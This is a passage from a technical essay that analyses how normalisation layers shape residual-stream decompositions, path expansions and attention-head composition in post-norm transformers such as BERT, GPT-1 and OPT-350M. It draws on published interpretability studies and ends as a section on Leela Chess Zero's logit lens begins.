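*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "distributive law" of LayerNorm. It is exact as long as σ(y) is computed from the whole sum.

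They used the rule to measure how much of a token's vector after a single BERT attention sublayer comes from other tokens. They split the sublayer's output at position i into a part that comes from other positions and a part that comes from i itself, through the residual connection and through attention from i to itself. The context-mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths. The table gives the average ratio in BERT-base on passages from Wikipedia.

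| What the calculation includes | Context-mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6% |
| Attention outputs and the actual residual vector | 22.3% |
| The same, after the norm | 18.8% |

Attention weights alone therefore badly misrepresent how much a sublayer mixes tokens. The drop from 22.3% to 18.8% can't come from σ, because the same σ divides both parts and cancels in the ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute it to the gain, which shrinks attention's output more than it shrinks the residual vector. A gain in BERT changes the stream for every sublayer that follows, whereas one in GPT-2 affects only the input to one sublayer.

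### Chaining the norms

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, carried the same idea through the whole network. Let D_n be the diagonal matrix Γ_n/σ_n, which is the gain of the nth norm divided by its scale at the position we are looking at. Let m_n be the mean that this norm subtracts. The first sublayer is attention. It writes w_1, and the norm after it gives

x_1 = D_1 (x_0 + w_1 − m_1 1) + β_1

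The second sublayer, the MLP, reads x_1 and writes w_2. If we substitute x_1 into the second norm and multiply out, we get

x_2 = D_2 D_1 x_0 + D_2 D_1 w_1 + D_2 w_2 + (β_2 + D_2 β_1 − m_1 D_2 D_1 1 − m_2 D_2 1)

A third sublayer would multiply everything here by D_3 and add its own write, also multiplied by D_3. After 24 sublayers, with P_n short for the product D_24 ⋯ D_n, the result is

final state = P_1 x_0 + Σ_{n odd} P_n w_n + Σ_{n even} P_n w_n + c

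The four terms are the input term, the attention term, the feed-forward (MLP) term and the bias term. Since the D matrices are diagonal, P_n is the entry-by-entry product of the gains from norm n onwards, divided by the product of the scales. The first attention write passes through 24 norms and the last MLP write through one. BERT also normalizes the embedding before the first block, so the embedding passes through 25.

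The bias term c contains everything the other three terms leave out: each norm's β, the means that the norms subtract, and the constant part of each sublayer's output. Here, w_n therefore means a write without its constant part. An attention head's value biases also belong in c, because the head's attention weights sum to one, so it adds the same bias whatever its attention pattern.

Kobayashi and colleagues subtract each part's mean from that part, whereas Mickus and colleagues leave the parts unchanged and subtract the whole mean in c. Both versions are exact. The first would put the centring matrix C between successive gains, and because C and Γ don't commute, the factors would no longer combine into a single diagonal matrix. The drawback of the second is that c varies with the scales and means at each token, and part of what it subtracts is the mean of the other three terms.

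Mickus and colleagues found that the entries of the sum matched those of BERT's output vectors to within 10⁻⁷, about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

### Deleting a write changes the direction of the rest

Mickus and colleagues' main caveat is that the four terms are not independent. Each term's scaling factor depends on the size of earlier states, and therefore on the other terms. GPT-2 has this problem too, but it is worse in post-norm, as a small example shows.

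In a simple example, x_0 = (1, 1, −1, −1), w_1 = (1, −1, 1, −1) and w_2 = (1, −1, −1, 1), with a gain of one and no biases. The three vectors are equal in length and at right angles to each other. The first sum, x_0 + w_1, has σ = √2, so the first norm multiplies both vectors by 0.71. Adding w_2 to the result gives σ = √2 again, so the second norm multiplies all three by 0.71.

| | Factor on x_0 | Factor on w_1 | Factor on w_2 |
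|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Frozen-scale prediction without w_1 | 0.50 | – | 0.71 |
| Actual result without w_1 | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |

Without w_1, the first norm does not rescale x_0, because x_0 already has σ = 1. The write w_2 is added after that norm, so the norm does not affect its scale. Deleting w_1 therefore makes x_0 larger relative to w_2, and the frozen-scale prediction has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length.

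In pre-norm, the final norm would divide all three vectors by √3, or the remaining two by √2 after the deletion. Those two would stay equal in size, though their common size would change. This is why freezing the scale at GPT-2's last norm keeps the tokens in the right order. We cannot count on this in BERT, even if we hold every later write fixed.

### What BERT's final state consists of

To compare the four terms, Mickus and colleagues take the dot product of each term with the final state and divide it by the final state's squared length. The four shares add up to one, and a term that points against the final state gets a negative share. The same calculation works for the state after any earlier block, so they could follow the shares through the network. They ran BERT-base on 10,000 English sentences (almost 900,000 tokens) from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings.

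The input term makes up most of the state at first but falls to 4.5% at the last layer. The attention term never averages above 30% at any layer, which is less than the amount of research on BERT's attention heads might suggest. The feed-forward term makes up 40% or more at most layers. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and still makes up as much as 23% of the output.

The bias term is a combination of at most 50 fixed vectors, two for each of the 25 norms, and only their coefficients change from token to token. So nearly a quarter of BERT's output can come from a subspace with at most 50 dimensions, out of 768. Mickus and colleagues suggest that this partly explains other researchers' earlier finding that BERT's output vectors crowd into one region of the space. However, the bias term's share includes the subtracted means. Under Kobayashi and colleagues' way of centring,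 the term would contain only learned biases, and its share could be different.

The shares also depend on the training task. Mickus and colleagues repeated the measurement on two copies of BERT, one fine-tuned to find names in text and the other to answer questions. In both, the input and bias terms had much smaller shares than in the original.

Only one of the four terms, the feed-forward term, can't be split further. An attention write is a linear function of the states it reads if attention patterns and scales are held fixed, so we can split it into contributions from earlier sublayers (the next section does this for two layers). An MLP's nonlinear activation function prevents this, as in GPT-2. To check whether BERT's MLPs are close enough to linear for this not to matter much, Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output, using all 900,000 tokens.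 Between 30% and 60% of the variance in the outputs remained unexplained, depending on the layer.

### A toy estimate of how fast contributions fade

A simple calculation gives a feel for how fast a post-norm network dilutes its input. Suppose that each norm leaves the state with a variance of one, and that each write adds variance v and is uncorrelated with the state. The variance before the next norm is then 1 + v, and the norm brings it back to one. Whatever was already in the state keeps 1/(1 + v) of its share, so after k sublayers

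input's share in post-norm = (1 + v)^−k

In pre-norm, the same writes pile up without any rescaling of the stream, so

input's share in pre-norm = 1/(1 + kv)

With v = 0.14 and k = 24, the input's share is about 0.04 in post-norm and 0.23 in pre-norm. Post-norm also shrinks early writes more than late ones, so the first write ends up with a share of 0.006 and the last with 0.12, about twenty times as much. In pre-norm, every write has a share of 0.03.

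This is only an illustration, with v chosen to bring the post-norm figure close to BERT's measured 0.045, so the agreement is not evidence that the assumptions are right. In real models, the gains are not one, and the writes are correlated with the state and with each other. Still, 0.14 is a plausible value for v. A context-mixing ratio of 22.3% means the part from other tokens is roughly 0.29 times as long as the part from the token itself, or 0.08 times in squared length. That ratio covers only attention, and the MLPs' writes may well be larger.

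Mickus and colleagues point out that the MLP writes after attention within each block, so its output passes through one fewer norm, which probably makes the feed-forward term larger. In the toy model, the increase is a factor of 1 + v, or 14%. If v is anywhere near 0.14, the order of the sublayers explains only a small part of why attention's share is lower than the MLPs'.

The pre-norm formula assumes that all writes have the same size, but in real models they often grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's norm grew almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. If the writes in between were uncorrelated with the stream at layer 5, that earlier stream would account for about 1/24 of the squared norm at layer 41. So a pre-norm network can dilute its early contents as much as BERT does if training makes its later writes large enough. Post-norm causes this dilution even when all the writes are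 the same size.

### From the final state to token logits

BERT is trained to predict selected words, each of which has been replaced with a mask token, swapped for a random word or left unchanged. Mickus and colleagues tested how well each term supports this task by itself. They gave some of the terms to BERT's own output head and, separately, to a new linear classifier trained on the same terms. The table shows the percentage of words that each predicted correctly.

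| Terms kept | BERT's own head | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| Feed-forward | 1.4 | 53.8 |
| Bias | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Feed-forward and bias | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| All except bias | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 |

The feed-forward term alone is nearly useless to BERT's own head, but a new classifier scores 53.8% using it. The term therefore contains useful information, but BERT's head can only use it if the vector also contains the bias term. A low score with BERT's own head doesn't show that a term is unimportant.

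Even from the bias term c, the new classifier reaches 9.7% accuracy, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The vectors in c are fixed, so any information it carries about a particular word must come from the scales and means that multiply them.

On other tasks, leaving out some terms can even improve results. A classifier trying to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words did slightly better with the attention term alone (66.7%) than with the full vector (66.0%), and scored 64.6% with the feed-forward term alone.

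In GPT-2, the next step would be direct logit attribution, but in BERT this doesn't work directly. Mickus and colleagues describe the output head as a projection, but the released head contains more than one matrix. A copy of TensorFlow's code for it on Code Climate, a code-review service, has a dense layer with an activation function, then a LayerNorm, and a bias with one entry per token in the vocabulary. With e for BERT's final state, and W and b for the dense layer's weights and bias, the full calculation is

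logits = W_U LayerNorm(GELU(W e + b)) + b_vocab

where W_U reuses BERT's embedding matrix. The product W e still splits into four terms, but GELU acts on their total. For simplicity, replace GELU with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the attention term contributes 2 to some entry and the feed-forward term contributes −1.5, ReLU returns 0.5. Applied to each term separately, it would return 2 and 0. There is no unique way to divide the 0.5 between the two. The LayerNorm after it is less of a problem, since it adds only one more scale to freeze.

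One could extend the sum to the logits by freezing GELU as well. GELU multiplies its input by a number between zero and one that depends on that input. Holding this number at its value from the run makes the step linear, so the terms would add up to the exact logits for that run. But this requires freezing 768 more numbers per position, each of which depends on all the terms together, so the sum would be even less useful for predicting the effect of removing a term.

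This obstacle comes from BERT's head, not from post-norm in general. The original transformer's decoder is also post-norm, but it multiplies its last state by a single matrix to get the logits, so with frozen scales the logits also split exactly into a sum. A later section describes a logit lens that researchers built for a post-norm network using this decomposition.

### Do the shares generalise?

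An exact sum can still be a poor explanation, and Mickus himself later tested whether the numbers it produces are useful. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, trained six translation models into English. Three of them translated from Russian and differed only in their random seed, and the other three translated from Slavic languages, Indo-European languages and a wider mix. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and split the decoder's output vectors in two ways. One followed the 2022 method, with separate terms for attention to the source sentence and attention to the translation so far. The other used a local linear approximation of the MLPs to trace everything back to the source, the translation or the biases. For each term they recorded its length relative to the whole vector and the cosine of the angle between the two. (Multiplied together, these give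 the share from the 2022 paper.)

They first compared these numbers when the model wrote its own translation and when they fed it the reference translation. The two sets of averages were almost perfectly correlated over training (rank correlations above 0.986), although one would expect the model to behave rather differently in the two cases.

Next they checked whether the numbers changed along with translation quality. They often did when averaged over the whole test set, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot between models that should have been alike. For the cosine of the bias term, the correlation with BLEU was 0.10 for one Russian seed and 0.41 for another. Correlations for individual sentences were often much lower.

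The last test checked whether the three Russian models developed more similarly to one another than models trained on different languages. They were more similar on some measures with the 2022 decomposition, but no difference was statistically significant with the other decomposition. Mickus and Vázquez conclude that evidence for explanations of this kind is "thin", and that an observation about one model does not necessarily hold for another.

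None of this affects the algebra, which is exact for any post-norm model, but it does affect how much we can conclude from BERT's 0.045 or 23%, which come from a single pre-trained model. Some measurements of this type are stable across seeds. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the context-mixing ratio for 25 versions of BERT-base with different seeds and got an average of 17.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. They also found that attention sublayers in BERT-base and BERT-large mix more context into frequent words than into rare ones, but this pattern disappears or reverses in several smaller BERTs. So each measurement needs its own check across models.

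### A head-by-head version for detecting generated text

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, used a finer decomposition to decide what to remove from a text detector. They write the final state as a sum of the input, the MLP outputs and the output of every attention head, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text. They leave out the gains so that these multipliers are plain numbers instead of diagonal matrices. Without gains, all the centring steps also reduce to one, because centring a vector twice is the same as centring it once. BERT and RoBERTa (a BERT variant with the same layout) have gains, so the formula is not exact for them. This doesn't affect the experiments, because the researchers switch heads off in the real network and never compute the terms.

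Kuznetsov and colleagues tell human text from generated text with a simple classifier that uses the average of RoBERTa's final vectors. It is almost perfect on the kind of text it was trained on but much worse on other kinds. They suspected that some heads supply features specific to one topic or style. On a dataset with five types of text, switching off all heads in the first layer raised the average accuracy on unfamiliar types from 73.0% to 76.0%, though the change for individual pairs of types ranged from −7.1 to +18.9 points. Switching off all heads in the fourth layer instead gave 74.6% and a narrower range, from −1.6 to +8.4 points.

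Switching off individually chosen heads seemed to work better. On a second dataset, accuracy on unfamiliar text rose from 70.1% to 79.2%. But the heads were chosen using examples from every type of text and every generator in that dataset, so the test material was no longer truly unfamiliar. With the same heads switched off, accuracy on the first dataset rose by only 1.3 points for new types of text and fell by 2.8 points for new generators.

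Switching off a head removes its term from the sum, but it also changes the stream that every later sublayer reads. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge this indirect effect but cite earlier work that found such effects to be small in CLIP, a model that links images and text. That seems doubtful for RoBERTa's first layer. If its writes fade at roughly the rate in the toy estimate, the first attention write makes up less than 1% of the final state, and most of the effect of removing it probably comes through the later sublayers that read it.

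## A two-layer post-norm transformer: paths and head composition

BERT's final state splits exactly into one term per write, but to see how one layer feeds another, we need one term per route through the network. The smallest model with interesting routes is an attention-only transformer with two layers. We assume it uses RMSNorm without gains, and we hold its attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed at their values from one run.

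### The same four paths

Stack the embeddings of all token positions into a matrix X_0, with one row per position. With frozen patterns, each attention layer is a linear map on this matrix, H_1 or H_2, which sums the outputs of the layer's heads. A norm with a frozen scale multiplies X by a diagonal matrix D, whose entry for each position is one divided by the scale there. (For BERT, the D matrices had one entry per dimension. Here they have one per position.) The two layouts give

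pre-norm output = D_f (Id + H_2 D_2)(Id + H_1 D_1) X_0

post-norm output = D_2 (Id + H_2) D_1 (Id + H_1) X_0

where Id leaves its input unchanged and D_f belongs to the final norm of the pre-norm model. The same symbol stands for different numbers in the two lines. In pre-norm, D_1 comes from the size of the embedding, and in post-norm from the size of the embedding plus the first write. Multiplying out gives four terms each.

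| Path | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | D_f | D_2 D_1 |
| First layer only | D_f H_1 D_1 | D_2 D_1 H_1 |
| Second layer only | D_f H_2 D_2 | D_2 H_2 D_1 |
| Both layers | D_f H_2 D_2 H_1 D_1 | D_2 H_2 D_1 H_1 |

Post-norm has the same four paths as pre-norm, but the norms along them differ. A pre-norm path passes through the final norm plus one more for each layer it goes through, so the four paths have one, two, two and three norms. Every post-norm path has exactly two, because both norms act on the stream itself and no path can skip them.

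This has a consequence that I think is easy to miss. If each norm had the same scale at every position, D_1 and D_2 would be plain numbers, 1/σ_1 and 1/σ_2, and the post-norm output would be

(1/σ_1σ_2) (Id + H_1 + H_2 + H_2 H_1) X_0

That is the norm-free expansion times a constant. Under the same assumption, pre-norm gives

(1/σ_f) (Id + H_1/σ_1 + H_2/σ_2 + H_2 H_1/(σ_1σ_2)) X_0

where the paths have different factors, which is why Elhage and colleagues found them hard to compare. In post-norm, all paths go through the same set of norms. The equations without norms would then give the right relative weights for post-norm and the wrong ones for pre-norm.

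### Scales belong to positions

In a real model, the scales vary from token to token, so the order of the factors matters. D_1 H_1 divides a head's output by the scale at the position that receives it, whereas H_1 D_1 divides each input by the scale at the position it comes from. These operations differ because attention mixes positions.

Suppose two positions have scales 1 and 2 at the first norm, and a head at the second position attends equally to both. Let a and b be the vectors it would fetch from them. D_1 H_1 gives (a/2 + b/2)/2, so a and b have equal weight. H_1 D_1 gives a/2 + b/4, so a has twice the weight of b.

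For a path that carries the token at position k to j through a first-layer head, and on to i through a second-layer head, the post-norm factor is

(A^{h2}_ij / σ_2,i) · (A^{h1}_jk / σ_1,j)

The first norm contributes its scale at j, the position the first head writes to, whereas in pre-norm it would contribute its scale at k, the position that head reads from. The pair of heads still acts like one virtual head, but its attention pattern is A^{h2} D_1 A^{h1}, so intermediate positions with a small scale count for more.

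Every path therefore crosses every norm, but paths can cross the same norm at different positions. At output position i, the direct path and the paths through the first layer alone all have the factor 1/(σ_1,i σ_2,i), so we can compare them from weights and attention patterns without knowing either scale. Paths that the second layer brings in from position j have the factor 1/(σ_1,j σ_2,i) instead, whether or not they used a first-layer head to reach j.

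Without gains, the state entering a post-norm sublayer has an RMS of one (for the first sublayer, this requires a normalised embedding). Adding a write with an RMS of r below one gives a scale between 1 − r and 1 + r. If writes are small, a single norm's scale therefore can't vary much between positions, so σ_1,i and σ_1,j are close. In deep networks, the differences can still build up because a path multiplies the scales of many norms.

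### Doubling one write

The terms above are paths from the embedding. If we instead treat each layer's write as a finished vector, as in the decomposition of BERT, the coefficients in post-norm become unequal. For example, with two dimensions and one position, let the embedding be e = (1, 1) and the layers' writes be w_1 = (1, −1) and w_2 = (0, 1).

In post-norm, e + w_1 = (2, 0) has an RMS of √2, so the first norm multiplies e and w_1 by 0.71. Adding w_2 gives (1.41, 1), whose RMS is 1.22, so the second norm outputs (1.15, 0.82). We next double w_1 and leave w_2 unchanged.

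| | Factor on e | Factor on w_2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Post-norm, w_1 doubled | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Pre-norm | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pre-norm, w_1 doubled | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |

A larger first write shrinks everything in the output equally in pre-norm, whereas in post-norm it shrinks the embedding relative to the second write, although neither vector has changed.

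The example holds w_2 fixed to isolate the effect of the norms. In a real model of either kind, the doubling would change the direction the second layer reads, and therefore its output.

In post-norm, the paths have equal factors (when scales don't vary) but the writes have unequal factors, because the second layer reads a stream that the first norm has already divided by σ_1. Its write therefore contains the factor 1/σ_1 before it joins the stream, and the embedding gets the same factor directly from the norm. Without norms, a linear second layer writes more when the stream vector is longer. In post-norm, the second layer's input always has the same size and the older contents shrink instead, which gives the same proportions. Pre-norm neither increases the late write as the stream grows nor shrinks the older contents, so its late writes are smaller, relative to the early contents, than they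 would be without norms.

### Post-norm as pre-norm with larger writes

This suggests rewriting a post-norm network so that its stream becomes a plain sum again. Let F_n be any sublayer, attention or MLP, and let s_n be the scale of the norm after it:

x_n = (x_{n−1} + F_n(x_{n−1})) / s_n

Now undo the divisions. Let S_n = s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_n be the product of all scales so far at a position, with S_0 = 1, and define y_n = S_n x_n. Multiplying the equation by S_n gives

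y_n = y_{n−1} + S_{n−1} F_n(x_{n−1})

Without gains, x_{n−1} has an RMS of one, so the RMS of y_{n−1} is simply S_{n−1}, and x_{n−1} is y_{n−1} divided by its own RMS. Substituting both, and dropping the index,

new y = y + RMS(y) · F(y / RMS(y))

This is the pre-norm formula with an extra factor of RMS(y) in front of F. The last state of the post-norm network is y divided by its RMS, which is what a pre-norm model's final norm would produce. So post-norm without gains is exactly pre-norm with each write multiplied by the stream's current RMS at the position that receives the write.

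In the example, y starts at (1, 1) and becomes (2, 0), which has an RMS of √2. The second write is therefore added as √2 · (0, 1), which gives (2, 1.41). Dividing this vector by its RMS, √3, gives (1.15, 0.82), as before.

The derivation assumes that the embedding has an RMS of one. BERT normalises its embedding, so it meets this assumption except for the norm's gain. If a model doesn't normalise its embedding, the first sublayer reads the raw vector, and the formula holds from the second sublayer on.

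One can also go the other way. Dividing a pre-norm stream by its size at every step turns it into a post-norm network whose writes are divided by the size that the unnormalised stream would have. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNorm*, use a version of this with a fixed schedule in place of the measured size. They divide the pre-norm stream after k sublayers by √(k+1), which cannot affect the output because the final norm cancels it. The update becomes

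new x = √(k/(k+1)) · x + (1/√(k+1)) · F(Norm(x))

A 125-million-parameter model trained in both forms with three random seeds reached average final losses of 3.4450 and 3.4451. This difference is much smaller than the spread between seeds.

Zheng and colleagues see each layer as an optimisation step. In post-norm, the sublayer's output is the step, and the norm projects the result back onto a sphere. In pre-norm, the factor 1/√(k+1) makes the steps smaller with depth, like a decaying learning rate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that post-norm training is often unstable because it lacks this decay. However, the steps only shrink if the writes don't grow with the stream, and in GPT-2 XL the writes seem to grow. Its stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer, which is what the rewritten post-norm formula would give if each write added 4.5% to the stream's variance and was uncorrelated with it.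 So a pre-norm model can learn, on average, the growth that is built into post-norm. It cannot easily match that growth token by token, because its sublayers receive no direct information about the stream's size.

Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, found the same relation in an idealised model. They leave out MLPs and gains, set the query, key and value matrices to the identity, treat depth as continuous time, and follow only the direction of each token's vector. In all the layouts they study, the direction moves according to the same rule, divided by a speed factor. The factor is 1 for post-norm and the length r of the token's vector for pre-norm. Multiplying every pre-norm write by r would cancel the difference, as in the formula above. Since r differs between tokens, the two layouts do not follow the same trajectory at different speeds, and they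 warn against that reading.

They also analysed the case where all tokens start at right angles to each other. If r starts at one, the tokens begin to turn towards each other equally fast in both layouts. Late in the network, their similarity changes at a rate that falls like e^(−2t) in post-norm and like 1/t³ in pre-norm. Post-norm tokens end up pointing in nearly the same direction much sooner, after which further layers have little effect. Trained value matrices are very different from the identity, so we can't infer from this how quickly tokens become alike in a real post-norm model, but it does show that the extra factor on the writes can have a large effect over many layers.

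### Gains between writer and reader

Gains complicate this because they act on dimensions. A gain matrix Γ commutes with D, which acts on positions, but not with a head's W_OV. In the two-layer model, the path through both heads now contains the product

Γ_2 W_OV^{h2} Γ_1 W_OV^{h1}

and the direct path contains Γ_2 Γ_1. In general, suppose sublayer m writes through W_O^m and a later sublayer n reads through W_I^n. The virtual weights between them are

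pre-norm: W_I^n Γ_n W_O^m

post-norm: W_I^n Γ_{n−1} ⋯ Γ_{m+1} Γ_m W_O^m

In pre-norm, the only gain is the reader's, and it folds into the reader's weights. In post-norm, the product must include every gain from the writer's own norm through the last norm before the reader. Mickus and colleagues use the same product for BERT, but continue it to the output.

The effect of the gains builds up with distance. Between the first and the last attention module of BERT-base lie 22 norms. If one dimension had a gain of 0.9 at all of them and another had 1.1, the first would shrink to 0.10 of its size and the second would grow to 8.1 times its size. Two heads that look well matched when one multiplies only their own matrices could then be communicating mostly through a few dimensions. (Real gains vary from norm to norm, so the accumulated difference could be smaller or larger.)

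We can still move the gains out of the stream if none of them is zero. We define G_n = Γ_n ⋯ Γ_1, then replace every reading matrix W_I^n with W_I^n G_{n−1} and every writing matrix W_O^m with G_{m−1}^{−1} W_O^m. The product of a new reading matrix and a new writing matrix equals the virtual weight above, and the stream in these coordinates is a plain sum with one scalar factor on each write. That factor is no longer the RMS of the new stream, because the network still computes the RMS with the gains applied. With LayerNorm, the biases and the subtracted means become additional writes.

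Post-norm gains also affect which directions in the stream are special. Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it and all the matrices that interact with it without changing the model's behavior. RMSNorm in a pre-norm model preserves this symmetry once the gains are folded into the reads, because rotating a vector does not change its RMS. In post-norm, the gains stretch the stream along its coordinate axes after every addition. A rotated model would need to stretch it along other axes, which a gain cannot do. This is a reason to look at individual coordinates of a post-norm stream, though they may not mean anything.

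### Q-, K- and V-composition

Return to the model without gains. The second layer reads (e_i + w_i)/σ_i at position i, where w_i is the first layer's write there and σ_i is the scale of e_i + w_i. The score between positions i and j is

(1/σ_iσ_j) (e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + w_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j)

The four terms are the match between the two embeddings, Q-composition, K-composition, and Q- and K-composition together. All four have the same factor, so the norm doesn't strengthen one kind of composition relative to another.

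A pre-norm model gives the same expression, because its second layer also reads the normalised sum of the embedding and the first layer's write. If the embedding has an RMS of one, the first layers also read the same input, and two models with the same weights have identical attention patterns in both layers. They first differ in the stream after the second layer. The two-layer induction head, in which a previous-token head feeds a later head's keys, would therefore work in post-norm without changing its weights.

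A third layer is the first to read writes with unequal coefficients. Its post-norm input at position i is

(1/σ_2,i) ((e_i + w_1,i)/σ_1,i + w_2,i)

Suppose σ_1 is √2 at both the query and the key position, as in the two-dimensional example. Leaving out the shared factor from the second norm, the terms of the score have these factors:

| What the two sides contain | Factor | Factor with σ_1 = √5 |
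|---|---|---|
| Embedding or first write on both sides | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Embedding or first write on one side, second write on the other | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Second write on both sides | 1 | 1 |

The last column corresponds to the doubled first write, which can change where a head attends. Suppose a third-layer head has a fixed query whose dot product is 3 with the embedding at position A and 2 with the second layer's write at position B, and nothing else in either key affects the scores. If both positions have the same scales, post-norm weights these dot products as 2.12 and 2, so the head attends more to A. Doubling the first write at both positions changes them to 1.34 and 2, so the head attends more to B, even though the first write doesn't contribute directly to either score. In a pre-norm model the dot products would stay at 3 and 2, with a shared divisor.

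A shared divisor makes the softmax sharper or flatter, but it cannot reverse the order of two keys with the same scales.

V-composition also scales the two earlier layers' writes unequally, but without the squaring. If the third-layer head copies from position j, it scales the second layer's write by 1/σ_2,j and the first layer's by 1/(σ_1,j σ_2,j). The norm after the third layer then divides both by the scale at the receiving position.

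Models with MLPs reach this point earlier because "third layer" here means the third sublayer, which in BERT is the attention module of the second block. That module reads the first attention write after two norms and the first MLP write after one. K-composition between the heads of the first two blocks therefore already competes with an MLP write that has been divided one time fewer. The first heads' writes and the embedding still have equal coefficients at that point.

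### What composition scores still measure

The numerator of Elhage and colleagues' weight-only composition score is the Frobenius norm of the product of the two heads' matrices. This norm is the typical size of the later head's response if the earlier head copies random vectors with no preferred direction.

In a post-norm model without gains, the same formula still measures how well a write lines up with a read, but the score is less reliable for comparing writers. In pre-norm, everything a head reads at one position is divided by the same number, so two earlier heads with equal scores and equal-sized inputs contribute about equally. In post-norm, the earlier head's write has gone through more norms. In the toy estimate for BERT, where each write adds 14% to the variance, every norm multiplies the existing contents by 0.94. A write from the first attention module passes through 22 norms before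 the last attention module reads it, while one from the second-to-last passes through two. With equal scores and equal-sized inputs, the later write would then contribute about 3.7 times as much.

With gains, the plain product describes a connection that doesn't exist in the network. The matrices to multiply are

K-composition: W_QK G W_OV^{h1}

Q-composition: W_QKᵀ G W_OV^{h1}

V-composition: W_OV^{h2} G W_OV^{h1}

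where G is the product of all gains between the two heads. One also has to choose what to divide by. Dividing by the norm of G W_OV^{h1} asks how well the later head reads what is left of the write. Dividing by the norm of W_OV^{h1} also counts how much the gains have shrunk or enlarged it. The random-matrix baseline should include the same G, since uneven gains change the result for random matrices too.

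Even a corrected score leaves out the scales, the attention patterns and everything that passes through an MLP. It is best used to list candidate pairs to test by running the model.

### Post-norm decoders: GPT-1 and OPT-350M

Two released post-norm decoders, GPT-1 (OpenAI, 2018) and OPT-350M (Meta, 2022), are better suited to testing this than BERT, because BERT attends in both directions and predicts masked words. The other OPT models are pre-norm.

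The OPT code handles both layouts with one setting. Hugging Face documents it as `do_layer_norm_before`, and it is on by default. In the version used by vLLM, a program for running language models, the model has an extra norm before the output only if this setting is on. A post-norm model doesn't need one because its last block already ends with a norm. OPT-350M's token embeddings have fewer dimensions than its residual stream, so a matrix converts between them. This matrix is linear, so it becomes part of W_E in a path expansion.

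GPT-1 and OPT-350M don't normalise the embedding before the first block, so their first attention module receives vectors of varying size. Apart from the gains, the rewritten formula starts to apply one sublayer later.

The composition scores and induction-head tests of Elhage and colleagues come only from pre-norm models, so we can't infer from them how strongly heads compose in GPT-1 or OPT-350M, or whether these models form induction heads in the usual way. The algebra shows that the routes exist, but not which of them trained models use. Post-norm models might rely more on composition between nearby layers, since older writes fade, but larger early writes or suitable gains could offset this fading.

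The behavioural test for induction heads, which uses repeated sequences of random tokens, needs no correction for post-norm. The post-norm OPT-350M and the pre-norm OPT-125M would make a natural comparison, though they also differ in size and depth.

To measure how much the paths of each order contribute, the rerunning procedure must save every normalisation scale from the original run, along with the attention patterns, and reuse both in the later runs. Otherwise the norms would rescale the stream when the heads' outputs were missing, and the differences between runs would no longer correspond to sets of paths. With the scales fixed, the procedure works on the attention-only model just as it does without norms.

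A cleaner comparison would use two models that differ only in layout. Zheng and colleagues trained such pairs, but to compare losses rather than study heads. With 125 million parameters and 512-token sequences from a collection of books, the post-norm decoder reached a loss of 3.4855 and the pre-norm decoder 3.4437. With 4,096-token sequences, a loss spike ruined the post-norm run. Small matched pairs are therefore feasible, but post-norm becomes harder to train in more demanding settings.

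### Tool support

TransformerLens supports some post-norm models, but its older defaults suit pre-norm ones. Its original class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each model and folds the norms into the weights when loading it. Version 3 added TransformerBridge, which, according to the TransformerLens documentation, wraps the Hugging Face implementation and provides the same interface for recording and changing activations. The wrapped model therefore keeps its norms where its original code puts them.

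In May 2026, TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures` package listed adapters for BERT and OPT but not for GPT-1. An adapter provides access to a model's parts, but it doesn't make every analysis valid for that model.

According to the TransformerLens source code, the bridge loads the raw weights by default. It folds and centres them only if the user turns on a compatibility mode, presented in the migration guide as a way to match the old class. The raw weights are safer for post-norm models. Moving the LayerNorm gains into the next reads would change the model, because the gains also act on the residual connection. Centring the writes would do no harm, since the LayerNorm right after each addition removes the mean.

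The library also has a class for composition scores. Anyone applying it to BERT or OPT-350M should check whether its matrix products include the gains between the two heads, because multiplying only the two heads' raw weight matrices would leave them out.

The labels in such tools can also be wrong. A comment in the TransformerLens source code groups Bloom, an open multilingual model, with BERT as "post-LN", but Bloom's blocks are pre-norm. Both models apply a norm to the embedding, and the code next to the comment uses that norm's output as the starting vector. This is the right x_0 for a path expansion of either model, but Bloom's paths from x_0 follow the pre-norm formula.

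## Leela Chess Zero: the logit lens in a post-norm network

In a post-norm network, an intermediate state passes through several more norms before it reaches the output head, and their gains change it. The logit lens skips these norms because it applies the head directly to the intermediate state. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built a version of the lens that includes them. The numbers below come from their 2026 revision unless marked otherwise.

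### The network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but Sandmann and colleagues study the moves the network prefers without search. The network is a transformer with 15 blocks, and its token positions are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has a 768-dimensional stream, and every square can attend to every other, as in BERT. Sandmann and colleagues call the blocks layers and number them from 0, so "layer 13" is the second-to-last.

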